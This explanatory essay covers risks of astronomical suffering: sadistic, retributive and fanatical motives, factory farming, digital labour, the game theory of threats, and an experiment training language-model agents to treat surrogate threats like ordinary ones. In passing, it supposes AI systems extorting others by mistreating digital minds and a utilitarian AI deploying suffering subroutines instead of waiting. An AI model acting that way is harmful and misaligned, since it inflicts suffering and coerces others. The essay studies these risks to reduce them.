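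Most of these technologies could do a great deal of good. Baumann says that advanced technology and space settlement aren't bad in themselves but raise the stakes, because they also have large potential benefits.

He worries more about particular technologies, such as detailed simulations, that would make suffering far easier to create. He borrows a comparison from Bostrom, who likens invention to drawing balls from an urn. Some of the balls are black, and these represent technologies that make mass destruction much easier.

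One way to identify such technologies is to ask how much of the benefit would remain without the dangerous feature. Researchers can simulate traffic or an epidemic without making the simulated people detailed enough to feel, so adding that detail might do little for the research while making vast suffering possible. The benefits of automation are much harder to separate from its dangers, because the ability to do work without people would also let a perpetrator manage without helpers. Cultured meat has far more potential for benefit than for this kind of harm, since it is hard to see how anyone would use it to cause suffering on a large scale.

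Strong defensive technology protects people from attack, but it also protects anyone causing suffering within their own territory, because outsiders can no longer deter them. Baumann thinks this may be a bigger concern for s-risks than strong offensive weapons. He considers a future with such strong defences quite possible if civilisation spreads between galaxies, since the distances alone could make attacks difficult.

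Whether the possible happiness from creating vast numbers of minds can offset the possible suffering depends partly on ethics. Someone who thinks it is good to create happy beings can weigh one against the other. Knutsson finds it especially problematic to impose a risk of great harm for the sake of a "pure benefit", meaning one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He thinks it is right to drive a little less carefully than usual to get an injured person to hospital and spare them chronic pain, even though this slightly increases the risk to pedestrians, but wrong to impose the same risk just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Another of his examples of a possible pure benefit is creating a new individual with a happy life. On this view, the chance of creating enormous numbers of happy minds would be a poor reason to accept even a small risk of creating minds that suffer terribly.

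## People who want others to suffer

Technology that could create vast suffering is most obviously dangerous if someone who wants others to suffer controls it. Baumann describes three such motives: sadism, hatred of another group, and the wish to see wrongdoers punished. They can overlap, and he thinks war reinforces all of them, but they differ in how common they are and how many people would defend them.

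*Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism broadly enough to cover all three, as "an intrinsic preference for there to be more suffering (given a certain context)". The preference may be conditional and need not involve pleasure. Someone who thinks an enemy deserves to suffer, and finds it fair when the enemy does, counts as a sadist in this sense even without enjoying it. Psychologists usually mean something narrower. *The pleasures of hurting others* (Buckels) defines everyday sadism as a disposition to take pleasure in others' suffering.

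### Sadism

A lot of behaviour that looks sadistic may have other causes. Buhler gives the example of bullfighting, whose spectators may enjoy an impressive performance and feel little empathy for the bull without wanting it to suffer. He therefore looks for behaviour that is hard to explain unless the suffering itself is part of the appeal. His examples include players of online games who deliberately annoy others and enjoy their frustration, people who seek out videos of strangers being humiliated, and children who bully a sibling at home, with no audience and no status at stake. In several surveys, a substantial number of people agreed with statements such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment".

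Together, these examples make it hard to deny that some people want others to suffer, although each could have another explanation. For example, a child who bullies a sibling in private may want control more than the sibling's unhappiness. Buhler doesn't estimate how many people have this preference.

Psychologists study sadism as one of four traits called the Dark Tetrad, along with psychopathy (callous and impulsive behaviour), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance) and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). Researchers usually measure the traits by asking people how strongly they agree with a list of statements. Buhler objects that people can agree with some of the statements without wanting suffering for its own sake. Someone may be excited by watching a fist-fight because they like fights, and someone who says they have humiliated others "to keep them in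 line" is describing humiliation as a means to an end.

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) reports two experiments that tested whether the questionnaires predict behaviour. The first had 71 participants (Association for Psychological Science, *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain*), who chose among four unpleasant tasks, including killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs and cleaning toilets. People with high sadism scores volunteered to kill bugs more often than others did.

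In the second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with noise. When this was easy, Buckels and colleagues found that sadism and the other dark traits all predicted unprovoked aggression. Some participants had to earn the chance by crossing out letters in a Latin text. The British Psychological Society's *A laboratory study of "everyday sadism"* reports that only the sadists were willing to do this. This result is more informative because it suggests that they valued harming someone enough to work for it. In the threshold model, they are the people who would still act when harming others is harder.

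Later work casts some doubt on what the questionnaires measure. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, participants (about 380, judging from the statistics) read short descriptions of someone causing emotional harm. Scores on a standard sadism questionnaire had a correlation of 0.37 with willingness to inflict similar harm, but only 0.13 with positive feelings about it. The scores thus account for about 14% of the variation in willingness and less than 2% of the variation in positive feelings. When the researchers controlled for a separate measure, which they call affective sadism, the questionnaire no longer predicted positive feelings about emotional harm. For harm in general, its correlation with positive feelings was higher, at 0.22. A high score may therefore indicate a readiness to hurt people more than enjoyment of their distress.

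Evidence from video games is also mixed. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* found that people with higher sadism scores were in a better mood after playing either a violent or a nonviolent game, and the correlation didn't differ significantly between the two. Only the drop in bad moods seemed specific to the violent game.

### From the laboratory to large-scale cruelty

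Harm in laboratory experiments has to be mild. Besides tasks involving bugs and noise, *Our Vulnerable Dark Side* lists tasks in which participants choose how much hot sauce another person must eat or how long that person must keep a hand in ice water. Such tasks can show that people differ in their willingness to hurt a stranger for no gain, but not whether anyone would want to hurt millions of people or keep doing so for years. Someone who enjoys upsetting one opponent may be satisfied with that.

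An s-risk would require a motive that grows with the number of victims, or at least doesn't fade. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and co-authors (2026) suspect that most malevolent people don't have such a motive. They describe these people as having relatively self-centred and opportunistic preferences, and think others could probably buy them off.

Circumstances also affect how much harm people do. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* warns that the studies linking sadism to personality are correlational, so they don't show that a trait causes the cruelty. It also describes an experiment in which people who thought of themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* asked participants to crush between two and ten ladybugs with a machine, although the switch only made a noise. Participants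 felt less bad about killing from a distance.

If these results hold for more serious harm, the same person might do more damage through a computer, to victims who seem nothing like them, than they would face to face. Althaus and co-authors similarly argue that with a powerful enough AI system, acting on a cruel preference might be as quick and abstract as answering a question about it.

### Retribution

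Few people would defend hurting others for fun, but many think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when the suffering deters and reforms nobody. This view is called retributivism, and researchers can look for it by studying punishment that has no practical use. Buhler quotes a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, who cite two relevant findings. People playing economic games take revenge even when they know they will never meet the other player again. When people decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it would prevent future harm.

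One objection is that players in these games are following a habit from everyday life, where people do meet again and revenge does deter. Buhler's evolutionary explanation is partly compatible with this. He suggests that a desire for revenge evolved because it deterred others from exploiting those who had it. But the desire itself would be for the offender to suffer, and it would persist even where there was nothing to deter.

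Wanting someone to suffer terribly is much more extreme than taking money from a cheat. Althaus and co-authors looked for this desire in a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries. They kept the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly and met some other conditions. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. They also said how long the most immoral people should experience unbearable pain, and what proportion of humanity deserves such pain forever.

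The authors call a response "consistent and concerning" if the person agreed with a statement, chose "forever" for the duration, and put the proportion at 1% or more. The shares were:

| Statement | US, UK, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
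| If I could create such a system, I would | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Some respondents may have answered carelessly. Someone who clicked at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a given statement and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "forever", so about a 4% chance of meeting all the criteria, which is well below the reported shares. People who always choose the highest option are a bigger problem, because "forever" was the last option. The researchers also asked what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives, and caught some of these respondents by excluding anyone whose two proportions added up to more than 110%.

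The data are still noisy. In Pakistan, only 13% of the sample met the inclusion criteria. Of those who did, 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% met all three criteria. The drop suggests that many people who agreed with the statement didn't mean it literally, or hadn't thought about it. Participants also came from online panels, which don't represent their countries, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. A stricter sample of 748 gave similar, though somewhat less retributive, results.

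Even if respondents answered sincerely, the survey is better evidence that some people approve of endless punishment in principle than that they would inflict it. No serious theologian appears to have proposed that people build a hell, and most believers would probably call the idea blasphemous, since both Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God. But approving of endless punishment might be enough to stop people from objecting if someone else inflicted it.

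The survey also gives some reason to treat retribution and sadism separately. Wanting to create hell correlated at only 0.25 with scores on a sadism questionnaire, which the survey used because none of its items mention people deserving to suffer. People who scored higher were more likely to want a hell, but the link is too weak for sadism to explain most of the support.

### Hatred and fanaticism

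Group hatred can target people who have done nothing wrong. Baumann traces this hatred to the human tendency to divide the world into an ingroup and an outgroup, which in extreme cases becomes a desire to harm the outgroup as much as possible.

Althaus and co-authors think this hatred is most dangerous as part of ideological fanaticism, which they define by three characteristics. Fanatics are absolutely certain of their factual and moral beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means necessary, including violence. Althaus and co-authors think the most dangerous cases require all three. A Nazi who doubted his racial theories might change his mind, for example, and hatred does little harm if the person who feels it is unwilling to act on it.

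Fanaticism could also remove two limits on ordinary retributive feelings. Most people want to punish only a small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want the punishment to be extreme or permanent. A fanatic may think everyone who disagrees with the ideology is irredeemably evil, and so may want to punish far more people, far more severely.

The authors' main evidence is a list of 116 events since 1800 in which intentional mass killing caused more than 100,000 deaths, 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, and the authors judge that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of them. The exceptions are King Leopold's rule over the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states. In a separate analysis of events with more than 500,000 deaths, they attribute 69% of the deaths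 to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones.

These figures depend on classifications by the essay's authors, who say they aren't historians. The figures are also somewhat circular, because willingness to use violence is part of the definition of fanaticism, which makes people who commit mass killings more likely to count as fanatics. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay objects that ideologies which present themselves as free and rational can also lead to atrocities. The reader cites the killing of between 500,000 and 1 million people in 1965–66, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers.

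Death counts also don't measure a wish for others to suffer, since a movement may want a group gone without caring how much its members suffer. Althaus and co-authors say that torture is plausibly the most relevant harm for s-risks, and that they counted deaths because deaths are easier to measure.

They very roughly estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or about 6–12% of the world's population, are ideological fanatics. They use support for ideological violence as a proxy, and some of their evidence fits, such as surveys on whether violence against civilians in defence of a religion can be justified. But some fits badly, such as a question about whether God has called Christians to exercise dominion over American society, which doesn't mention violence. For ethno-nationalism, they found so little data that their estimate ranges from 50 million to 400 million people.

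The number of fanatics matters less than what they control. By one count, only three authoritarian states are clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. These figures don't show how fanatics might gain more power.

### Whether suffering is the aim

People can take part in cruelty without wanting anyone to suffer. Governments torture prisoners to get confessions, frighten opponents and keep control. The people who carry out the orders may be obedient, afraid or ambitious. Althaus and co-authors accept that many followers of fanatical movements weren't true believers. They suggest that some Nazi party members began with only moderate antisemitism and came to express more extreme views because doing so helped their careers and dissent could be deadly.

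The bug-killing experiments show how hard it is to infer a motive from an act. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* describes versions in which an experimenter tells participants to kill bugs in a rigged coffee grinder that harms no bugs. Some researchers have used the number of bugs people try to kill in such tasks to measure obedience. Buckels and colleagues treated much the same act as a sign of cruelty. Their interpretation is reasonable because their participants could choose a different task, but many people who commit atrocities have no easy alternative.

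Althaus and co-authors reply that the suffering in Nazi concentration camps, the Soviet Gulag and similar systems often seemed to go beyond what deterrence, interrogation and control required. They take this as a sign that retribution was also a motive. The inference is plausible but hard to test, because excessive cruelty can itself be a way to intimidate people, and officials may misjudge how much cruelty their purposes require.

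The timing of leaders' beliefs is better evidence that the hatred was sincere. Hitler set out his racial theories and called for violence in *Mein Kampf*, almost a decade before he took power, so he can't have invented them to justify what he did in office. Lenin and Mao also embraced violence long before they ruled. This suggests that all three believed in their ideologies, but not that they valued their victims' suffering for its own sake.

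If future machines can do the work of followers, a leader's own motives would matter more and followers' motives less. And if technology provides harmless substitutes for cruelty that serves some other purpose, the desire for suffering itself might account for a larger share of cruelty than it has in the past. Althaus and co-authors expect something like this because they think outcomes will depend increasingly on what powerful agents value and less on accidents and natural causes.

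A larger share of future cruelty could still be a small risk. In *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, Buhler (2025) considers it very unlikely by default that any agent would create astronomical suffering out of sadism, even though he defines sadism to include hatred and retribution.

### Whether the motives would last

A desire to make others suffer can cause an s-risk only if it lasts until the technology exists. DiGiovanni argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide that retributive values are relatively likely to last. Few people want indiscriminate suffering, he says, but the intuition that wrongdoers deserve to suffer is common and appears throughout history. It is therefore probably not an accident of one culture or period, and he expects it to continue unless people argue against it.

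Social approval of retribution, which DiGiovanni doesn't mention, is another reason to expect it to outlast indiscriminate cruelty. A politician can campaign on harsher punishment, but someone who enjoys cruelty usually has to hide it. Baumann hopes that social pressure and the law will restrain sadism, but both work less well against a motive that most people regard as a form of justice.

However, what people consider a fitting punishment has changed a great deal. Courts once used methods of execution designed to maximise pain, and most no longer do. Many Christians now believe that unredeemed souls will eventually be saved or cease to exist, rather than suffer forever. Support for extreme punishment matters far more for s-risks than the feeling that wrongdoers deserve something bad, and it could decline even if that feeling persists.

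It is less clear how long sadism will last. Buhler suggests that it may have helped our ancestors intimidate enemies and dominate rivals, in which case it could be hard to eliminate. But he also cites research finding that children who enjoy torturing animals are likely to be victims of abuse. If abuse is part of the cause, reducing child abuse would make sadism rarer.

Fanaticism has declined since the early 1940s, when fanatical regimes controlled much of Europe and Asia, but some ideologies have survived enormous social and technological change. In a reply to a reader, Althaus adds that conflicts over values could become more important as people grow richer. If nobody has to worry about jobs or prices, their remaining disagreements may be mostly about ultimate values, and fanatics are the least willing to compromise on those.

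People might also give up these motives if they thought carefully about them. Althaus and co-authors suggest that many people with malevolent traits wish they didn't have them, whereas fanatics are more likely to endorse their values. Althaus and co-authors also consider a proposal for AI systems to serve what people would want if they knew more, reflected more, and were more like the people they wished to be. Fanatics might wish to be more devout and less open to doubt, so this kind of reflection could make them worse.

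Knowledge should help in some cases. Fanatical hatred often depends on factual claims, such as the claim that some group is secretly responsible for most of society's problems. Someone who accepted evidence that this was false would lose much of their reason to hate the group. The authors doubt that many fanatics would accept it, because fanatics seem to want their beliefs confirmed more than they want to find out whether they are true. But the authors suggest that some fanatics might agree to a neutral process of learning, because they are confident that it would prove them right.

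Retributivism is less vulnerable to new facts, because people who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about what an offender deserves. Althaus and co-authors reject it, partly because they think desert requires a kind of free will that they don't believe in. They also discuss the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who has described a vivid fantasy of making Hitler suffer. Sapolsky is adamant that he would never want to act on it. His understanding of the causes of human behaviour appears to restrain him, though he still has the feeling.

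Other people defend retributivism after long reflection, usually with the condition that a punishment must be proportionate to the offence. That condition seems to rule out endless suffering, since a person can do only finite harm in a lifetime. A traditional religious reply is that an offence against an infinite God deserves infinite punishment. Someone who accepts that reply could reflect carefully, believe in proportionate punishment, and still think some people deserve to suffer forever.

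## Suffering as a by-product or a means

People who feel no cruelty or hatred can still have reasons to make others suffer. The suffering may be a by-product of producing something cheaply, or a means of pressuring an opponent. In both cases, they would be content to get the same result without the suffering.

### Factory farming

Meat production is the best-documented example of large-scale by-product suffering. DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, says people killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. The human population roughly doubled in that time, so the number killed per person roughly tripled. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data, puts the total for 2024 at 87.9 billion. That is 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Some of the difference from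 the 2020 figure may be because the two sources count different species.

Most of the growth in the number of farmed animals killed is in small birds. Faunalytics finds that the number of chickens and ducks killed per person has risen steadily, while the numbers of cows and pigs per person seem to be levelling off. It takes more than a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow, so people who switch from beef to chicken to save money greatly increase the number of animals on farms, without anyone intending it.

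Slaughter counts don't show how the animals lived. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that they also leave out some deaths, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry. The share of animals on factory farms is a common indicator of living conditions, though "factory farm" has no agreed definition. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) uses the American criteria, under which a farm must confine its animals for at least 45 days a year and hold more than a set number. The criteria don't cover how much room each animal has. By this measure, about 99% of American livestock were on factory farms in 2022.

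Global figures are much less certain. The Sentience Institute estimates that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live on factory farms at any given time. It warns that the figure for land animals relies heavily on data with an unclear methodology. Its estimate of the number of farmed fish ranges from 39 to 216 billion.

World Animal Protection's *Factory Farming* (2025) counts 76 billion factory-farmed animals in 2020, more than DiGiovanni's total for all farmed land animals that year, so the sources evidently count differently. A share based on yearly slaughter would also be higher than 74%, because most chickens live less than two months, so one place in a chicken shed can account for several deaths a year.

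Factory farming is a good precedent in some ways. The animals can't bargain, vote or take their business elsewhere, so their suffering costs the producer nothing. Competition makes it hard for any one farmer to treat them better, since giving hens more room raises costs and may drive customers to a farmer who doesn't. Sotala and Gloor cite the writer Scott Alexander on this kind of trap, in which people must sacrifice some of their values or lose out to competitors who will.

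Factory farming is a weaker precedent in other ways. Farmed animals evolved the ability to suffer, but designers of digital workers might be able to leave it out. Factory farming is also recent and may not last, and some writers expect technology to make cruel production obsolete, so it is better evidence that large-scale suffering can start as a by-product than that it would continue for millions of years.

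Slavery is an older precedent. Sotala and Gloor note that advances in seafaring made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and that traders shipped close to 12 million Africans. Slavery continued even though its victims could say that they were suffering, so knowing that others suffer is not always enough to make people stop. DiGiovanni treats most of the suffering under slavery as a by-product, except for corporal punishment, which slaveholders inflicted on purpose.

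### The price of avoiding suffering

By-product suffering occurs when avoiding it would cost more than the agent is willing to pay, as with the producer who would spend an extra $10 on a harmless method but not $30. A completely indifferent agent would cause suffering for any saving, however small. Baumann also includes agents who would prefer a harmless method but are "not willing to bear the necessary costs".

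The cost of preventing suffering falls per potential victim as scale grows if people pay it once, but not if they pay it for every potential victim. Suppose a company would pay up to $1 per digital worker to avoid suffering. If a painless design costs $1 million to develop and nothing to copy, the company will develop it once it needs more than a million workers. If the painless design instead needs no development but uses $2 more electricity per worker, the company won't adopt it, however many workers it needs.

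The cost of giving farm animals more room is mostly per animal, so the total grows with the industry. Designing software minds that don't feel pain might instead be a one-off cost. If so, the enormous populations that would make an s-risk possible could also make painless designs very cheap per mind.

This depends on people being willing to pay more when there are more victims, and they may not be. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who describe people as numb to the suffering of great numbers. If the company in the example would pay at most $1,000 in total, it would not spend $1 million on the painless design, even for a trillion workers.

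### Digital labour

DiGiovanni suggests that future agents could force astronomical numbers of digital beings to do the computing work of an intergalactic civilisation. He doesn't know how hard it would be to design these beings to suffer little or not at all. He thinks this kind of s-risk would be unlikely by default if that were very easy, but that some agents might not have enough reason to try if it were difficult.

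One reason it might be difficult to build artificial minds that don't suffer is that pain is useful. Sotala and Gloor suggest that, since evolution produced pain, it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. Baumann similarly suggests that learning may be more efficient with negative reward signals, which are numbers that mark an outcome as bad. But evolution could only modify existing nervous systems, while engineers have more freedom. A program can also use a negative number without feeling anything, so efficient learning needn't involve suffering.

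Suffering could also result if unhappy minds work harder than happy ones. Sotala and Gloor discuss Bostrom's scenario in which most minds are brain emulations that work constantly. Bostrom points out that anxious emulations might be more productive than happy ones. The economist Robin Hanson also expects emulations to spend most of their time working, but thinks they would generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor note that his optimism depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

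Sotala and Gloor also draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative and positive emotions have different functions. Fear and anger prompt specific responses, such as escape or attack. Joy encourages play and exploration, which build a person's skills and friendships over time. An AI that needed obedient workers with fixed responses might have a use for fear but not for joy. This argument applies a theory of human emotion well beyond its subject, and the same theory suggests that joy would be more useful than fear for work that needs creativity.

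Avoiding suffering sometimes requires delay. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives, which amounts to 3.6 × 10¹⁷ an hour. A classical utilitarian, who wants to maximize happiness minus suffering, would prefer to avoid suffering if other things were equal. But Sotala and Gloor argue that a classical utilitarian AI that took Bostrom's estimate literally might send out robots containing suffering subroutines rather than wait for a better design.

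### Simulations and entertainment

Researchers might create suffering to gain information, as they already do in some animal experiments. In DiGiovanni's example, a civilisation wants to know what other civilisations it might meet, so it simulates the evolution of many kinds of life. If the simulated animals could feel, many generations of them would suffer. The researchers might not relieve this suffering because intervening would make the results less accurate, or because it would take time and effort.

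In this case, avoiding suffering would make simulations less accurate. The loss is small for simulations of traffic or epidemics, and large only when the answer depends on details that might also make a simulated being sentient, such as how pain affects decisions. Unlike meat, information can also be copied, so a civilisation that had simulated the evolution of life in enough detail might not need to do so again, although forecasts of changing situations would need new simulations.

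Entertainment is another possible motive. Baumann contrasts gladiator fights and public executions with violent films and video games, which have no victims as long as they are fictional. Sotala and Gloor add that a player may kill thousands of computer-controlled characters in a single game. If future characters were sentient, a popular game could contain many times more minds than the rest of the civilisation.

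Most players, however, seem satisfied with characters that feel nothing. Sentient characters would become common only if they were more convincing, or cheaper to make, than characters that only act as if they feel. If a player insisted on real suffering, it would no longer be a by-product, because the player would want it for its own sake.

Spreading wild animals to other planets could also cause suffering as a by-product. DiGiovanni thinks people who value untouched nature might consider the result worth the suffering. A simulated wilderness wouldn't satisfy them, and if they object to any interference with wild animals, there may be no harmless alternative.

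### Why a threat can pay

An agent can also cause suffering to get something from someone else, even without hating them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and he is worse off too.

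Suppose a threatener gains 10 if the target yields, and loses 5 by carrying out the threat if the target refuses. Making no threat is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the target yields, the threatener's expected gain is:

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

The threatener's expected gain is positive when *p* is greater than one third, so a threat can benefit the threatener on average even if the target will probably refuse. At *p* = 0.4, the expected gain is 1, although the threat leads to harm 60% of the time.

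More generally, if the threatener gains *G* from success and loses *C* by carrying out the threat, threatening pays when *p* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). With *G* fixed at 10:

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Threatening pays if the chance of yielding exceeds |
|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 1 | 9% |

The formula doesn't include the harm to the target. That harm matters to an indifferent threatener only because a worse threat may make the target more likely to yield, which is an incentive to make threats worse. The extra resources needed to inflict greater harm usually limit this incentive, but technology could weaken that limit by reducing the resources required.

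### Why threateners carry out threats

Once a target has refused, the threatener loses 5 and gains nothing by carrying out the threat. A threatener who could reconsider at that point would back down, and a target who expected this would refuse. To be believed, the threatener has to commit in advance, for example by staking a reputation on the threat or programming a machine to carry it out. The commitment makes the target more likely to yield, but it also means harm follows if the target refuses anyway.

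Two sides may fail to reach a deal even if both would rather avoid this outcome. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon examined why this happens in wars between states. DiGiovanni cites his work and a 2022 essay by Jesse Clifton and colleagues, and argues that the known causes of conflict between rational people would also apply to AI systems, insofar as those systems act rationally.

One cause is that the threatener misjudges the target's resolve. Suppose the threatener in the example thinks the target has a 60% chance of yielding, but the real chance is 20%. The threatener expects an average gain of 4 but gets an average loss of 2, and carries out the threat four times out of five. More intelligent agents might make fewer such mistakes.

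Conflict can also happen when nobody makes a mistake, because each side knows things that the other doesn't. Suppose one threatener in four is serious, the rest are bluffing, and targets can't tell them apart. Any target that yields loses 10. If the threatener carried out the threat, half the targets would lose 30 and the other half would lose 60. A target that would lose 30 does better to refuse, because its expected loss from refusing is a quarter of 30, or 7.5. A target that would lose 60 does better to yield, because its expected loss from refusing is 15.

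Half of all targets therefore yield, which makes threatening worthwhile even for someone who will have to follow through. But serious threateners sometimes meet targets who refuse, so one threat in eight ends in harm. Each side could avoid this by telling the truth and being believed, but bluffers will also claim to be serious, and targets with 60 at stake will also claim to have only 30.

The parties may also disagree about who should give way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) warns that AI systems acting for people could fail to cooperate because they don't settle on the same efficient agreement when several are available. Each may hold out for the agreement that favours its own side.

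### Why compassion can attract threats

A threat to hurt strangers works only on a target who cares about them, because anyone else loses nothing by refusing. Suppose the target would lose 10 by yielding, and the threatener says that 100 strangers will suffer if the target refuses. A target who counts each stranger's suffering as a loss of 1 would lose 100 if the threatener followed through, and so has reason to yield even if the chance of that is only slightly above 10%.

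Digital minds could make this problem worse if they were able to suffer, because someone with enough computing power could create hostages rather than having to capture them. Sotala and Gloor mention that civilisations might deliberately create suffering to extort agents who want to reduce it, and that an AI might mistreat minds, or threaten to, for the same purpose.

Concern for others therefore makes by-product suffering less likely but can make threats more effective. The size of the second effect is uncertain, because a compassionate target also has a good reason to refuse. If yielding encourages further threats, it may save 100 strangers now but endanger thousands later. A threatener who expected this reasoning would have less to gain from choosing a compassionate target.

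### Refusing to yield

The simplest remedy is for the target to commit never to yield. If the threatener believes this, *p* is zero, and they can only lose 5 by making the threat.

The threatener has to learn of the target's commitment to refuse before committing to carry out the threat. If both have already committed, the harm is certain. The target also needs a way to recognise threats, which Baumann argues in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* is difficult because they are hard to distinguish from ordinary trade that benefits both sides. A target who refuses too broadly will miss good deals, while refusing too narrowly leaves it open to threats that look like offers.

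Baumann also worries that firmly refusing to give in to threats could invite punishment. Refusal leaves would-be threateners worse off, so they might harm agents who commit to it to deter others from doing the same. He thinks a strong commitment to refuse might still be worthwhile. A threatener can also lose a great deal by punishing people who will never give in.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant to make a failed threat harmless. The target adopts an extra, otherwise meaningless goal, hoping that threateners will attack it instead of what the target really values. In Baumann's example, Alice values her life but also comes to care strongly that no one makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody gets hurt if she refuses and he makes it.

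Alice might still give in and lose her money. Baumann wants her to respond to the new threats just as she would have to the old ones, so that threateners have no reason to object to the change. People can't easily give themselves a new goal, but the designers of an AI system might build one in from the start.

The surrogate goal protects Alice only if the threatener believes it is genuine. Otherwise he will threaten her original goal. Baumann suggests that AI systems might be able to prove their goals to each other, for instance by letting the other side run an accurate simulation of them. But once Alice has changed her goals, she would rather keep the change secret, since revealing it invites threats against the sphere.

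The two kinds of threat also have to be about equally attractive to the threatener. Suppose he loses 5 by carrying out a threat against the original goal. If he would lose 8 by attacking the surrogate, he will prefer the original threat. If he would lose 3, threatening is worthwhile whenever the chance that Alice yields exceeds 23%, down from 33%, so she can expect more threats. Death threats are illegal and making platinum spheres isn't, so the sphere surrogate might well lead to more threats. Prices, laws and technology change, so a surrogate that is well matched today may not be later.

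Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who alone knows how much carrying out each threat would harm him, for example through damage to his reputation or the reactions of third parties. A surrogate goal that suits one threatener may expose another to too much harm, and the target can't tell which threatener it faces. Baumann lists private information as one of two key obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*.

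Surrogate goals are also harder to use when a threat affects several agents. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, no single surrogate threat puts pressure on them all, and the threatener may go back to threatening Alice's life. The family would have to coordinate on related surrogates, and Baumann doesn't see how agents in general would manage this.

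### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether AI agents based on language models could respond to surrogate threats the same way as ordinary ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat. In the ordinary version, the threatener would spend money to harm the person the agent represents. In the surrogate version, the threatener would burn the same amount instead. A model that gave in to the ordinary threat 40% of the time, for example, was supposed to give in to the surrogate 40% of the time too.

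Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a method with three separate steps. In that method, a model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten version without having seen the original. If the model knew that only money was at stake, it might be less willing to give in.

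The researchers also checked for side effects, such as an agent pursuing the surrogate goal at the expense of its real work by protecting banknotes from every fire. They used 1,216 scenarios in which somebody's money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed responses by an estimated 1–5% at most, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

The models tested included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now well behind the best available. They could only give in or refuse. The experiment tested only the target's behavior, not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and choose to attack it. If the target takes both kinds of threat equally seriously, the threatener has no particular reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the target slightly less willing to yield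 to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if a threatener didn't know about the surrogate goal or ignored it.

### Agreements that make conflict less harmful

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves every party at least as well off however the conflict would otherwise have turned out. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study changes that both sides agree to in advance. They use a version of Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve:

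| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the agreement, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and the combination determines what they actually do. If both write "dare", chance decides the outcome, and they collide only 5 times in 12. The other improvements come from a third option, in which the second player concedes completely. She would never choose this in the original game, but it is worth 8 to the first player, who can give her some of the gain.

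The agreement makes a collision milder without making the players more reckless, because it halves both the rewards and the penalties for daring. Against an opponent who dares, swerving is better by 10 in the original game and by 5 under the agreement. Against one who swerves, daring is better by 2 in the original game and by 1 under the agreement. In both versions, a player should dare only if the chance that the opponent dares is below one in six. The players can therefore accept the agreement without settling who would have won.

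In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made such improvements substantially more frequent and larger than earlier methods did. The tests measured how often a suitable agreement exists, not how often real opponents would accept one. The players must also be able to bind themselves to the agreement, since a player who loses under it has a strong reason to ignore the result.

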